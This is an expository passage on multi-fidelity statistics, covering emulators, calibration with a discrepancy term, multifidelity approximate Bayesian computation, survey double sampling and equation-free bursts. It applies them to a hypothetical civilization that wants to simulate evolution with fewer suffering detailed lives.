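Xiong, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes*, tested this method and three others on a tsunami simulator with three levels of detail. A run took 17 seconds at the coarsest level and two and a half hours at the finest. They had 60 coarse runs, 40 intermediate ones and 10 detailed ones available for fitting, and predicted each detailed result with emulators that had not been fitted to it. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method had a typical error of 5.2% of the range of results, compared with 11.9% for a Gaussian process fitted to detailed runs alone.

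Kennedy and O'Hagan's method predicted better than the emulator that ignored the coarse runs, but its error ranges were too narrow. Only 6 of the 10 true results fell inside its 95% ranges, against 9 for the other emulator. Xiong and colleagues warn against reading much into percentages based on ten points. Still, if the ranges had been right and the errors independent, 6 or fewer results would have fallen inside them only about once in a thousand tries.

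Their other test used a model of plant growth in the Netherlands, with 100 coarse runs and 30 detailed ones. The detailed version has two leaf-growth parameters that the coarse version lacks, just as a simulated nervous system has properties that a survival table lacks. Adding the coarse runs with Kennedy and O'Hagan's method reduced the error only from 15.9% to 14.9%. A more flexible emulator, which lets the relationship between the two levels be nonlinear and vary from one setting to another, reduced it to 7.9%.

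*Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* (2026) notes that such nonlinear methods generally outperform Kennedy and O'Hagan's, especially when the levels are related nonlinearly. But on the tsunami simulator, with its 10 detailed runs, the flexible emulator had an error of 12.4%, slightly worse than using no coarse runs. This is a problem for the civilization, which may well need a flexible emulator to relate tables to nervous systems but wants to make few detailed runs.

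### Calibration and the simple machine

An emulator predicts a program's results from its parameter values. Calibration is the reverse process of searching for parameter values that make the program's results match observations. For example, the civilization could adjust the coarse program's 97% chance of surviving the day until the program reproduced what happens in detailed runs or in nature.

The difficulty is that a program can be wrong in ways that no parameter value can fix. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, deal with this by adding a term called the discrepancy:

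observation = model prediction + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy is the part of the difference between model and target that would remain even with the right parameter values. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) points out that the discrepancy plays the same role as the correction in a two-level emulator, except that it links a model to reality rather than to another model.

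A well-known example by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan from 2014 shows what happens without it. A simple machine turns effort into work. The model assumes that work is proportional to effort, so work = θx, where x is the effort and θ (theta) is the machine's efficiency. The real machine has friction and loses more work the harder it runs. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) gives the true curve as

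work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At low effort the machine delivers 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, so its true efficiency is 0.65. Suppose we take 31 measurements at evenly spaced efforts from 0.2 to 4, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.01. The best-fitting straight line through the origin has θ = 0.565, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.0008, so the estimate is more than 100 standard errors from the true value.

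More data makes this worse, because a hundred times as many measurements would cut the standard error to a tenth but leave the estimate near 0.566. The extra measurements locate the best straight line more precisely, but its slope still differs from the curve's slope at zero. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) also finds, in a version of this example, that the simplified model's estimate converges to the wrong value as the uncertainty shrinks.

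The mistake is easy to see here because the line runs below the measurements at moderate effort and above them at high effort. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the leftover errors form a smooth pattern like this one. The pattern could easily go unnoticed in noisier data, such as the outcomes of ten histories with a standard deviation of 10.

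#### Why adding a discrepancy is only half a solution

In the slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), O'Hagan adds a discrepancy term to the simple machine, a Gaussian process with a mean of zero, and reports that the estimate of efficiency then behaves quite differently. But no number of measurements can now separate the efficiency from the discrepancy, because measurements give only the sum of the predicted work and the discrepancy. For example, at an effort of 4 the machine delivers 2.17 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65, which predicts 2.60, fits this with a discrepancy of −0.43, and an efficiency of 0.5, which predicts 2.00, fits it just as well with a discrepancy of +0.17.

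Only outside knowledge can do that. For example, someone who knows that friction has no effect at very low effort can require the discrepancy to start at zero with zero slope, which forces the efficiency to be 0.65. *Physical Parameter Calibration* reports that the method performs well with such prior information, but that this information includes strong conditions on the discrepancy's slope, which are hard to obtain. Nobody is likely to know how the error of a survival table changes as animals become more intelligent.

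Studying several related cases together may help. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) fits a toy model to simulated data from ten individuals. Ignoring the discrepancy between the model and the data gave biased and overconfident estimates. Sharing information about the discrepancies across individuals reduced the uncertainty by 70% on average. A civilization could also assume that its coarse program makes similar mistakes on similar planets, though it would need to check that assumption too.

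Whether a wrong parameter matters depends on what it is used for. The simple machine's fitted value of 0.565 predicts work between efforts of 0.2 and 4 better than the true efficiency does, because it makes up for the missing friction, but it fails for a different machine. Similarly, suppose the coarse program leaves out learning, and calibration raises daily survival from 96% to 97% to compensate. The program may then match the detailed runs well. But on a planet where the predators are too fast for learning to help, it still gives animals a 40% chance of surviving 30 days, when the true chance is 29%.

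### Provisional decisions from coarse runs

Besides fitting the coarse program to the detailed one, the civilization may need to calibrate the detailed program itself, for instance to find the mutation rates at which its insects adapt as fast as real insects do. Approximate Bayesian computation does this by trial and error. It draws a parameter value at random from a plausible range, runs the program, and accepts the value if the simulated results are close enough to the observed ones. The accepted values show which mutation rates are compatible with the observations. The method needs a great many simulations, and it rejects most of the values it tries.

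Prescott and Baker (2018), in *Multifidelity Approximate Bayesian Computation*, replace most of the detailed runs with coarse ones. Each trial has four steps:

1. Draw a parameter value and run the coarse program with it.
2. Accept or reject the value provisionally, with a weight of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
3. Run the detailed program as well with probability η₁ (eta) after an acceptance, or η₂ after a rejection.
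4. If the detailed run reverses the decision, change the weight to 1 − 1/η₁ for a wrong acceptance, or to 1/η₂ for a wrong rejection.

The unusual weights make up for the coarse program's unchecked mistakes. Suppose η₁ is 0.25 and the coarse program wrongly accepts four values. On average, one of them gets a detailed run and a weight of 1 − 4 = −3, while the other three keep a weight of 1. The total is 0, which is correct for four bad values. Similarly, if η₂ is 0.125 and the coarse program wrongly rejects eight good values, on average one gets a weight of 8 and the other seven get 0, for a correct total of 8.

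The final answer is a weighted average over all the trials. It has a small bias because it divides by the total weight, which is uncertain, but the bias vanishes as the number of trials grows. The method uses the same idea as the correction estimator, but chooses at random which trials to correct.

#### How often to check

Prescott and Baker derive the checking probabilities that give the most precision for the computing time. If all detailed runs take equally long, and suffering replaces computing time, their result for acceptances becomes

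η₁ = √(share of acceptances that are wrong × w / (right acceptances − wrong acceptances))

where the bottom line counts both kinds of acceptance as shares of all trials, and w is the suffering ratio. As an illustration, let the coarse program accept 10% of values and be wrong about a tenth of those. With w = 0.01, the civilization should check about 11% of acceptances. With w = 0.0001 it should check only about 1%.

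The drawback of checking at 1% is that a wrong acceptance caught by the detailed program gets a weight of −88 and cancels 88 ordinary acceptances. Prescott and Baker modeled a virus infecting cells with a coarse program so accurate that mistakes were rare, and some of their runs became very inefficient when a mistake occurred. The worst cases followed a trial phase of 1,000 pairs that happened to contain no mistake of one kind. The checking probability then fell to its lower limit of 1%, and a later mistake received a weight of −99 or 100. A civilization with a very good coarse program should therefore check more often than the formula gives, at least until it has seen a fair number of mistakes.

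#### Measured savings

In another test, Prescott and Baker used a model of three genes that switch one another off in a loop. A coarse simulation took 17% as long as a detailed one. With 30 seconds of computing time per estimate, the method reduced the variance of three estimates by 32%, 70% and 44%, compared with checking every value in detail. With a 70% reduction, the method could match the original precision in about 30% of the time.

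In *Multifidelity Approximate Bayesian Computation with Sequential Monte Carlo Parameter Sampling*, Prescott and Baker (2020) combined the method with sampling in rounds, where each round concentrates on parameter values that looked promising in the last. They tested it on a network of 256 oscillators that synchronize with one another. The coarse model replaced them with two equations and took about 2% as long to run. The time spent on each parameter value fell by 85%. But the corrections add variance, so the method had to try well over twice as many values, and the total time fell by only 60%.

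The coarse model in this test was deterministic, so its runs could not share random draws with the detailed ones. The method still saved time because parameter values that did very badly in one model usually did very badly in the other. This is encouraging for evolutionary simulations, where paired histories may diverge quickly. A survival table that can't predict the outcome of a particular history may still show that a mutation rate is a thousand times too high.

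Cai and Adams (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Monte Carlo*, describe a related approach for a sequence of increasingly detailed models. At each step, it chooses a level of detail at random, usually a coarse one, and reweights the terms of a telescoping sum so that the answer approaches that of a perfectly detailed model. This works only if the models converge on that perfect model as the level of detail rises. Programs as different as survival tables and simulated nervous systems may not converge in this way.

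### What happens outside the training runs

Apart from a small bias, Prescott and Baker's method preserves the detailed program's answer by construction, as the correction estimator does. An emulator used on its own does not guarantee this, because its prediction for an untried setting depends on assumptions about how smoothly results vary. If those assumptions are wrong, the prediction can be wrong by any amount.

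The assumptions matter most outside the range of the detailed runs. In the temperature example, the correction falls by 1 point per degree. Suppose the true correction keeps falling at that rate, reaching −6 at 22°C and −14 at 30°C, and that the coarse scores at those temperatures are 64 and 70.

| Temperature | True detailed score | Emulator's prediction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22°C | 45.2 | 50.4 | 43 to 58 |
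| 30°C | 42.0 | 58.0 | 48 to 68 |

At 22°C the prediction is 5 points too high, but the error range still includes the true value. At 30°C the prediction is 16 points too high, and the error range no longer includes the true value. The emulator's correction has returned to the prior mean of 2, and the error range has stopped growing because the civilization assumed that corrections have a standard deviation of 5. Assuming a straight-line trend would have given the right answer here, but it would fail badly on a planet where the correction levelled off.

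The civilization can see that 30°C is outside the range of its runs. Extrapolation is harder to notice if the civilization uses an emulator inside the coarse program, for example to predict an animal's survival from its size, speed and senses. Evolution changes those traits, and eventually some lineage will have a combination that none of the detailed runs included. A new ability, such as learning by imitation, might not correspond to any of the emulator's inputs.

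Natural selection also favours body plans whose fitness the emulator overestimates, because it favours whichever plans have the highest predicted fitness. For example, if 100 untested body plans are equally good, and the errors in their predicted fitness are independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the plan with the highest predicted fitness will be overrated by about 7.5 points on average, and that plan will spread. An emulator that looks accurate across body plans in general could therefore be much less accurate for the ones that evolve.

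The civilization can get most of the benefit of an emulator without relying on these assumptions if it treats the emulator as another coarse program. It could use the emulator to predict the scores of thousands of histories, then correct the average prediction with detailed runs on a random sample of them. These runs have to be new, because an emulator matches the runs it was trained on more closely than it matches others. This corrects the average over all the histories, but the prediction for any single planet can still be wrong.

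### Choosing the next detailed run

Because each detailed run may cause so much suffering, the civilization should choose the runs it would learn the most from. Statisticians call this active learning. Dixon and colleagues' method determines how many exploratory runs to make, while active learning also determines their settings. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) describes the ideal rule, which is to consider every setting and level of detail and choose the next run that is expected to reduce uncertainty in the final answer the most per unit of resources used.

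Runs can be ranked by how much they reduce the uncertainty per unit of expected suffering. Suppose a detailed run would reduce the uncertainty by 0.5 points and contain 1 unit of expected suffering, while a coarse run would reduce it by 0.02 points and contain 0.01 units. The coarse run achieves 2 points per unit and the detailed run 0.5, so the coarse run comes first. Each additional coarse run reduces the uncertainty by less, until eventually a detailed run is the better choice.

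The best setting to run depends on the question. Chaudhuri and Willcox note that someone who only needs to know where a system fails should not aim to reduce an emulator's overall error. Suppose the civilization wants to know which planets have cooperation scores above 40. In the temperature example, the emulator's uncertainty is about five times as large at 22°C as at 12°C. But its whole 95% range at 22°C lies above 40, so a detailed run there is unlikely to change the answer. At 12°C the range goes from 39.3 to 41.9, so a detailed run could show whether the score is above 40.

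Much of the recent work concerns this kind of threshold. The review describes mfEGRA, a method that first picks the setting where it is least clear which side of the threshold the result falls on, then picks the level of detail that offers the most information for the computing time it takes. Chaudhuri and Willcox say that researchers still need to develop efficient rules for other questions, such as how bad the worst few per cent of outcomes are.

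Active learning calculates the value of a run from the emulator's own error ranges, which can be wrong. In the tsunami test, the ranges from Kennedy and O'Hagan's method missed 4 of 10 true results. If the ranges are too narrow for some kind of planet, active learning assigns little value to a detailed run there, even though the emulator's predictions are wrong. The civilization should therefore choose at least some of its detailed runs at random.

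The random runs can also be used to correct averages. If the civilization also wants to use deliberately chosen histories, it has to reweight them. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe a method for this called importance sampling. It uses coarse models to set which histories are more likely to get a detailed run, then gives those histories proportionally less weight. The average stays unbiased even if the coarse models are poor, as long as every history that matters to the answer has some chance of being selected.

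### Calibrating on real organisms

Records of real organisms already contain some of the information in detailed runs. Biologists have measured how long animals of many species live, how often genes mutate and how quickly populations adapt. Fossils show how body size changed over millions of years. Calibrating a coarse program on existing records adds no simulated suffering, because the events they record have already happened.

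Unlike detailed runs, real records can also reveal errors that the coarse and detailed programs share. If both programs predict that a population doubles, but the real one collapsed, the civilization learns that its detailed program is wrong too.

The records are most useful for short processes that have happened many times. Thousands of populations have encountered new predators or diseases, and Lenski's laboratory has watched bacteria evolve for tens of thousands of generations. But Earth is only one example of how a complete history turns out. Fossils preserve bones much better than behaviour, so they provide little evidence of how readily extinct animals cooperated.

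The main limitation is that all the records come from life on Earth, which shares one ancestry and one genetic code. A coarse program calibrated on them may work well for planets with similar life but fail without warning for life with a different kind of heredity. As with the simple machine, its parameters may have absorbed the effects of processes that the program leaves out, and those processes may work differently elsewhere. Adding more records from Earth would make the parameters more precise without removing this limitation.

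It would be sensible to calibrate on real records wherever life on Earth is a fair guide, and to save the detailed runs for conditions Earth has never had. Before running any detailed history, the civilization could test the approach by calibrating its coarse program on some groups of organisms, such as mammals and birds, and predicting others, such as insects. If those predictions fail, the program is unlikely to do better with life from another planet.

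## Sampling single lives inside a coarse history

All the designs so far use whole detailed histories, and even one such history contains about 10³⁴ lives. A civilization that wants to simulate only thousands or millions of lives in detail must instead run the history coarsely and simulate single lives, or short episodes, inside it.

Suppose a coarse history has reached a dry spring on some plain, where the program uses a table of survival and birth rates for a small burrowing animal. The civilization picks a newborn at random, simulates its body and nervous system, and lets it live out its life with the coarse program's weather, food and predators. Then it compares the animal's number of offspring with the number the table predicted. One comparison means little, because a single animal's number of offspring depends heavily on luck, but the average difference over many lives shows how wrong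 the table is.

### A prediction for every animal and a detailed life for a few

Survey statisticians worked out how to do this for human populations. In 1938 Jerzy Neyman described double sampling, in which a surveyor measures something cheap on a large sample and something expensive on a small part of it. Kono (1950), in *Note on the double sampling method*, explains the procedure. The cheap measurement sorts the large sample into groups, the surveyor takes the expensive measurement on some members of each group, and each group's average counts in proportion to the group's size. If both measurements follow a normal distribution, the variance is roughly

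variance = (σ²/n) × [1 − (1 − n/m)ρ²D]

where m is the size of the large sample, n is the size of the small one, and D is the share of the variation in the cheap measurement that the groups capture. With D = 1, this is the variance of the two-level estimator. Sorting into groups loses little. Kono calculates that bands one standard deviation wide give a D of 0.92. At a correlation of 0.95, with unlimited cheap measurements, the surveyor would then need 17% of the expensive measurements instead of 10%.

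The sampled animals need not all have the same chance of selection. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field from Statistics Canada, traces the general rule to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 and to Narain a year earlier. Each result gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, so a life with a 1 in 1,000 chance stands for 1,000 lives. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, combine this rule with a prediction for every member of a population of size N:

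estimate = average prediction + (1/N) × sum over sampled lives of (detailed result − prediction) / chance of selection

When every life has the same chance of being sampled, this is the basic formula of prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976.

For example, a population might contain a million animals that reproduce asexually, so it stays stable if they average one offspring each. The civilization simulates 200 of them in detail.

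| | Lowlands | Highlands |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Offspring per animal, from the table | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Detailed lives | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average of detailed minus predicted | +0.08 | −0.30 |

The average prediction is 0.95 offspring per animal. The lowland lives produced 8 more offspring in total than the table predicted, and each life stands for 9,000 animals, so they add 72,000 to the correction. The highland lives produced 30 fewer, and each stands for 1,000 animals, so they subtract 30,000. The sum is 42,000, or 0.042 per animal, so the corrected average is 0.992 and the population is almost stable. Without the weights, the correction would be −22/200 = −0.11, and the population would seem to shrink by 16% per generation.

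But 200 lives are far too few to tell whether the population is growing or shrinking. If offspring number has a variance of 1 within each habitat, the standard error is 0.09, and the population could well be changing by a tenth per generation in either direction. Part of this error comes from splitting the sample equally between habitats. Neyman showed in 1934 that the best split is proportional to each group's size times its standard deviation. Here that means 180 lowland lives and 20 highland ones, which lowers the standard error to 0.07.

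The civilization won't know the standard deviations at first. It could simulate a few lives in each habitat, then simulate more in the habitats where the table's errors vary most. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) studies designs like this, which collect the hard-to-obtain measurements in several waves.

Tossing a weighted coin for each animal gives each one its own chance of selection, but Skalnes and Oberst point out that it also makes the sample size random. A sample planned at 1,000 lives would typically be off by about 32. If the table is 0.1 too low for every animal and the sample happens to contain 1,032 lives, the correction comes to 0.103 instead of 0.1. They propose repeating the whole round of tosses, with suitably adjusted coins, until the sample has exactly the planned size. They prove that in large samples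 this is never less precise than a single round. It would also let the civilization fix the number of detailed lives in advance. They warn, however, that equal chances can work better if the predictions that guide the choice of lives are very bad.

### Short bursts of detail

A single detailed life shows how one animal fares in a world of coarse neighbours. To study something that happens between animals, such as an epidemic, the civilization could simulate a whole population in detail for a short time, skip ahead, and repeat. Kevrekidis, Gear and colleagues, in *Equation-Free Multiscale Computation*, describe how to do this when someone has a program for individual molecules, cells or animals but no equation for the population as a whole. They call the methods equation-free for that reason. One cycle goes as follows:

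1. Describe the population by a few coarse numbers, such as its density and average body size.
2. Create a detailed population with those numbers, which they call lifting.
3. Simulate it in detail for a short time.
4. Calculate the coarse numbers at the last two time steps.
5. Extend the straight line through those two points far into the future, and start again from there.

If the last two values are y₁ and y₂, a jump of M time steps leads to

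(M + 1)y₂ − My₁

For example, if average body size rose from 50.00 to 50.01 grams in the last generation, a jump of 90 generations at that rate takes it to 50.91 grams. With 10 detailed generations before each jump, the civilization simulates a tenth of the lives. It can also simulate small patches of land and fill in the gaps between them. If the patches cover a tenth of the distance in each direction, they cover a hundredth of the area. Together, the two methods reduce the number of simulated lives to a thousandth, which is still 10³¹ for a complete history.

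The jump multiplies errors too. If the last rise is by chance 0.02 grams instead of 0.01, the average ends up 0.9 grams too high. Kevrekidis and colleagues therefore stress reducing random variation, mainly by running many copies and averaging them.

A second difficulty is that a newly created population has the right averages but improbable details. Its animals might have no memories, or its parasites might be spread evenly among them. The method relies on these details becoming realistic quickly, while the coarse numbers hardly change. Kevrekidis and colleagues call this healing. The civilization would ignore the results from the healing period, but the animals would still suffer during it.

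Cisternas, Gear and colleagues (2003), in *Equation-free modeling of evolving diseases*, tried the method on simulated evolution. A virus mutates along a line of numbered strains, and people who have recovered from one strain are partly susceptible to later ones. The researchers described each population of about 10,000 people by 23 numbers and averaged over 250 copies. Healing took about 0.01 years of each 0.05-year burst, or a fifth of the detailed simulation. The bursts and jumps followed the same path as the uninterrupted simulation toward a steady wave of infection that moved from strain to strain.

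The 250 copies are a drawback for the civilization. One burst of all the copies contains 12.5 years of population life. Running the copies in bursts involves far fewer lives than running all 250 from start to finish, but it could easily involve more than running one population without any jumps.

When Cisternas and colleagues made mutations 10,000 times rarer, the steady wave broke up. Nothing happened for long periods, until a single mutant started a strain that swept through the population. They suggest handling such cases with methods designed for rare events. If a sweep happens once every 1,000 generations on average, a burst of 10 generations contains no sweep 99% of the time, and the jump then predicts no change. In the other 1%, a hundredfold jump predicts about a hundred sweeps. These predictions are right on average but useless for any one history.

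The gap between fast and slow changes may also vary over time. Karmakar and Dalal (2026), in *Generalised projective integration scheme in equation-free multiscale modelling*, note that existing versions of the method assume a nearly constant gap. Their version adjusts the lengths of the bursts and jumps as the gap changes, and it outperformed the older ones on three test equations, none of which involved chance or living things. In evolution, a new disease can transform a population within a few generations, which would leave little time to skip however the lengths were adjusted.

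### How selection compounds a small error

In most surveys, an error of a tenth of a per cent is harmless. In evolution it can decide the outcome, because each generation starts from the numbers the last one left. Suppose two types of animal are in truth equally fit, meaning that they leave equally many offspring on average, but the table gives one of them 1.001 times as many. The bias is 0.001. After t generations, the ratio between their numbers has grown by a factor of

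(1 + bias)ᵗ

In the coarse program, a very large population that starts with equal numbers of both types has, after 10,000 generations, about 22,000 animals of one type for every animal of the other.

To find the bias, the civilization could simulate lives of the overrated type in detail and compare their average offspring number with the table's. The usual standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and demand 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real bias. The number of lives needed is then

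(1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / bias²

With a variance of 1 and a bias of 0.001, that comes to about 7.8 million lives.

| Bias per generation | Change in the ratio over 10,000 generations | Unpaired lives needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.7 times | 784 million |
| 0.001 | 22,000 times | 7.8 million |
| 0.01 | 10⁴³ times | 78,000 |

The civilization also has to correct each type separately. Mozer shows that a single correction, averaged over two groups, leaves the difference between them just as biased as before, however large the sample. In the example, a pooled sample drawn half from each type would show that the table is 0.0005 too high on average. Subtracting 0.0005 from both types leaves the difference of 0.001 unchanged. If the table may be wrong about both types, comparing their detailed averages takes about 31 million lives.

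#### Pairing lives

Pairing each detailed life with a coarse one can reduce these numbers. With a correlation of 0.95 between partners, the 7.8 million would fall to about 760,000. But a table is unlikely to predict single lives that well. If its predictions account for 10% of the variance in offspring number, the civilization still needs 7.1 million.

The civilization may do better to simulate detailed lives in pairs, running the same newborn once as each type with the same weather, predators and random events. Suppose the type makes no difference in 99 pairs out of 100, and in the rest it changes the number of offspring by one, slightly more often up than down. The differences within pairs then have a variance of only 0.01. Detecting an average difference of 0.001 takes about 78,000 pairs, or 157,000 lives, which is 200 times fewer than without pairing.

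As with paired histories, this works only while the two lives stay similar. If one animal turns left where its twin turns right, they may meet different predators for the rest of their lives, and most of the difference in their number of offspring is then due to luck.

#### Errors too small to matter

In a finite population, chance hides the smallest biases. Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026), in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*, review the standard theory. It uses the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealized population whose gene frequencies fluctuate by chance as much as the real one's. What matters is the product of Ne and the fitness advantage s. By this theory, compared with a mutation that has no effect on fitness, a new mutation with a small advantage s is more likely to spread to the whole population by a factor of

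x / (1 − e⁻ˣ), where x = 2Ne × s

A bias in the coarse program acts like a false advantage. If the bias is a tenth of 1/(2Ne), a neutral mutation is only 5% more likely to take over than it would be without the bias. If the bias equals 1/(2Ne), the mutation is 58% more likely to take over, and at ten times 1/(2Ne) it is ten times as likely. A bias of 0.001 therefore raises the mutation's chances by only 5% in a population with an Ne of 50, but makes them ten times as high when Ne is 5,000.

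The civilization can therefore stop looking for biases smaller than 1/(2Ne), but detecting a bias of that size takes many simulated lives. The formula gives about 31 × Ne², which is 7.8 million lives for an Ne of 500 and 31 trillion for an Ne of a million. A population of Ne animals produces only 2Ne² lives in 2Ne generations, which is roughly how long selection of that strength takes to have a noticeable effect. So if the civilization wants to find every bias that could matter in one population, simulating unpaired lives saves no computation over simulating the entire population for that time. Sampling does save computation when the biases are larger, when pairing works, or when the civilization can use one corrected table for many populations and millions of generations.

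Small biases can also add up if they all point the same way. Suppose the table slightly overrates every mutation that increases body size and underrates every one that reduces it, each by a tenth of 1/(2Ne). If both kinds arise equally often, about 52.5% of the mutations that take over will increase size. This excess would be too small to notice among 100 such mutations, but among 10,000 there would be about 500 more increases than decreases, five times the imbalance that chance alone would typically produce.

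Even so, the sample can be tiny compared with a full history. If the civilization had to check a million traits in each of a million environments, with 7.8 million lives per combination, it would simulate about 10¹⁹ lives. One detailed history contains a thousand trillion times as many.

### Why painful lives can't be left out

A civilization that cares about suffering might want to simulate only the gentler lives, leaving out animals that starve or are mauled by predators. The estimate would then fail, because each life is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection. That weight is undefined when the chance is zero, and no other life can represent the one left out. Skalnes and Oberst's results therefore require every chance of selection to stay above a positive minimum.

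The omission matters because selection works largely through injury, hunger and disease, so much of what the table has to get right happens in painful lives. Suppose 2% of animals suffer a severe injury. The table predicts that they will have 0.20 offspring on average, but animals with nervous systems guard their wounds and have 0.25. The table's overall average is then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 too low, even if it is perfect for all other animals. If a competing type avoids these injuries and the table is right about that type, this error is enough to shift the ratio between the two types 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. Sampling only painless lives would not reveal the error, however many were sampled.

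The best remedy is probably to simulate painful lives rarely instead of never. Surveys have a similar problem with people who don't reply. *Sample survey theory and methods* describes Hansen and Hurwitz's 1946 proposal to post a questionnaire to everyone in the sample and then interview a random subset of those who didn't answer. The people interviewed also represent the other non-respondents.

The civilization could do the same at the moment before an injury. It would pause the simulation of the animal's life, then continue it with a chance of 1 in 10 and give the result ten times the usual weight. Otherwise it would end the simulation there. The best chance of continuing is inversely proportional to the square root of the suffering, so 1 in 10 is right if an injured life contains 100 times as much suffering as an ordinary one and the table's errors are about as large for both.

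Suppose an ordinary life contains one unit of suffering and a life with a severe injury contains 100. A thousand lives, 20 of them with severe injuries, then contain 980 + 20 × 100 = 2,980 units. If the civilization continues only 2 of the 20, the total is about 1,200, counting the early parts of the lives it stopped. The greater weights on the continued lives raise the variance by about 18%, so the civilization needs 18% more lives to compensate, which still leaves less than half the original suffering. Reducing the chance of continuing a severely injured life much further would be risky, since a life with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts 10,000 times and could dominate the estimate.

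Stopping a life early is safe only if its outcome is certain. A newborn caught by a predator will have no offspring if it has no chance of escape. But suppose predators catch 5% of the animals, and one in 50 of those escapes and later has one offspring. Treating every caught animal as dead again produces a bias of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.

Records of real injured animals could replace some of the painful lives, at least for species like those on Earth. Where there are no records, the civilization could leave the painful lives out and admit the uncertainty. If the 2% of animals that are injured might have anywhere from 0 to 1 offspring on average, the overall average is uncertain by 0.02, a range 20 times as wide as the bias that matters.

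### When evolution itself is the subject

A more basic objection is that the simulation replaces most of the nervous systems with statistics. This seems to defeat the purpose if the civilization wants to know how nervous systems produce cooperation or tool use, because the table contains only what someone thought to put in it.

Sampling partly answers the objection. The sampled animals have complete nervous systems, so they can behave in ways the table's makers never imagined. If this affects how many offspring they have, it will show up in the average error, a clue that a purely coarse program would never provide. The civilization can then look at those lives to find the cause.

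Simulating a detailed animal among coarse neighbours can still give the wrong answer. For example, a mutation might make an animal call out when it sees a hawk. Coarse neighbours follow their table and ignore the call, so the caller gains nothing and attracts the hawk. The sample correctly shows that calling is harmful in a coarse world, but detailed neighbours might learn to take cover and later help the caller in return. The correction estimator for whole histories would detect this because it compares the coarse program with a fully detailed one, whereas sampling single lives compares it with a mixture of the two.

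The remedy is to simulate whole groups in detail. A troop of 50 animals over 20 generations includes about 1,000 lives, and the civilization can choose troops at random and weight them as it would single lives. Animals near the edge of a simulated area still meet neighbours that are simulated only coarsely. Kevrekidis and colleagues surround each patch with a buffer zone and use only the results from the middle. With a patch 10 kilometres across and a buffer of 5 kilometres on every side, three quarters of the animals would live in the buffer. They would suffer as much as the others but contribute nothing directly to the estimate.

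Short bursts have another weakness. *Data-driven macroscopic dynamics of complex networks* (2026) gives the central assumption of equation-free methods: the coarse numbers determine their own future, even though nobody can write down the rule. Kevrekidis and colleagues, who suggest evolutionary biology as a possible use, say that nobody can establish this in advance. The assumption could fail for animals with traditions. If young apes learn from their mothers how to crack nuts, the skill exists only in their memories. A new burst that starts with freshly made brains will lose it unless the civilization knew to include nut-cracking among its coarse numbers.

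Sampling helps least with rare inventions. If one animal in a trillion makes the discovery that leads to a technological species, a random sample of ten million lives has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. The civilization could give promising animals a higher chance of being sampled, but it would have to recognize them first. In Ferguson and Ofria's replays of digital evolution, the mutations that made learning likely didn't look important when they occurred.

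Sampling can answer questions about how a known ability spreads, such as whether animals that remember cheaters have more offspring than those that don't. The civilization can simulate both types in detail, in groups large enough for cheating to matter. How such a memory first evolved is much harder to sample, because the decisive steps may have happened only once, in a few animals that weren't marked as special in any table.

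## Errors found in coarse models of evolution

A civilization choosing a coarse program would want to know in advance how large its errors are likely to be. Nobody appears to have compared survival tables with simulated nervous systems over many generations. But population geneticists routinely use a much milder simplification, called rescaling, and several groups have measured how it affects their results. They simulate a small population in place of a large one and make mutation, selection and recombination (the reshuffling of genes between paired chromosomes) proportionally stronger. The organisms, genes and rules stay the same, so rescaling changes far less than replacing brains with tables does.

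### Why a small population can stand in for a large one

Selection and chance both change how common a mutation is. Suppose half the gene copies in a population of 10,000 carry a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% in animals with two copies and by half that in animals with one. In each generation, selection increases the mutation's share by about 0.0125 percentage points, and chance moves it up or down by about 0.35 points. Over ten generations, selection increases the share by about 0.125 points, and chance moves it up or down by about 1.1 points.

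In a population of 1,000 where the same mutation raises fitness by 1%, selection is ten times stronger, and chance matters more because there are fewer animals. In one generation, selection contributes about 0.125 points and chance about 1.1 points, the same as over ten generations in the large population.

To rescale by a factor of Q, researchers divide the population size and the number of generations by Q, and multiply the mutation rate, recombination rate and selection strength by Q. They then convert the results back, for example by multiplying all times by Q. The justification comes from diffusion theory, which treats a mutation's share as varying smoothly. Outcomes in this theory depend only on products such as population size times selection strength, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Johri and colleagues trace the principle to a 1960 paper by Robertson on the limits of artificial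 selection.

Rescaling by a factor of Q divides both the number of organisms and the number of generations by Q, so the number of simulated lives falls by a factor of Q². For example, 10,000 organisms over 140,000 generations make 1.4 billion lives, and rescaling by 20 reduces this to 3.5 million.

The civilization could not easily rescale its detailed program, because that program has no setting for the strength of selection. How strongly selection favours sharp eyes, for instance, depends on what the predators do. The civilization could rescale a coarse program that contains genes, but the errors from rescaling would add to those from the tables.

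### Comparing rescaled simulations with full ones

In *Population size rescaling significantly biases outcomes of forward-in-time population genetic simulations*, Dabi and Schrider (2024) tested rescaling in ten models. Most had a population of 10,000 and a chromosome of 25 million DNA letters, with mutation effects based partly on estimates from human genomes. They compared full simulations with versions rescaled by factors of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and ran 1,000 replicates for each factor in most models.

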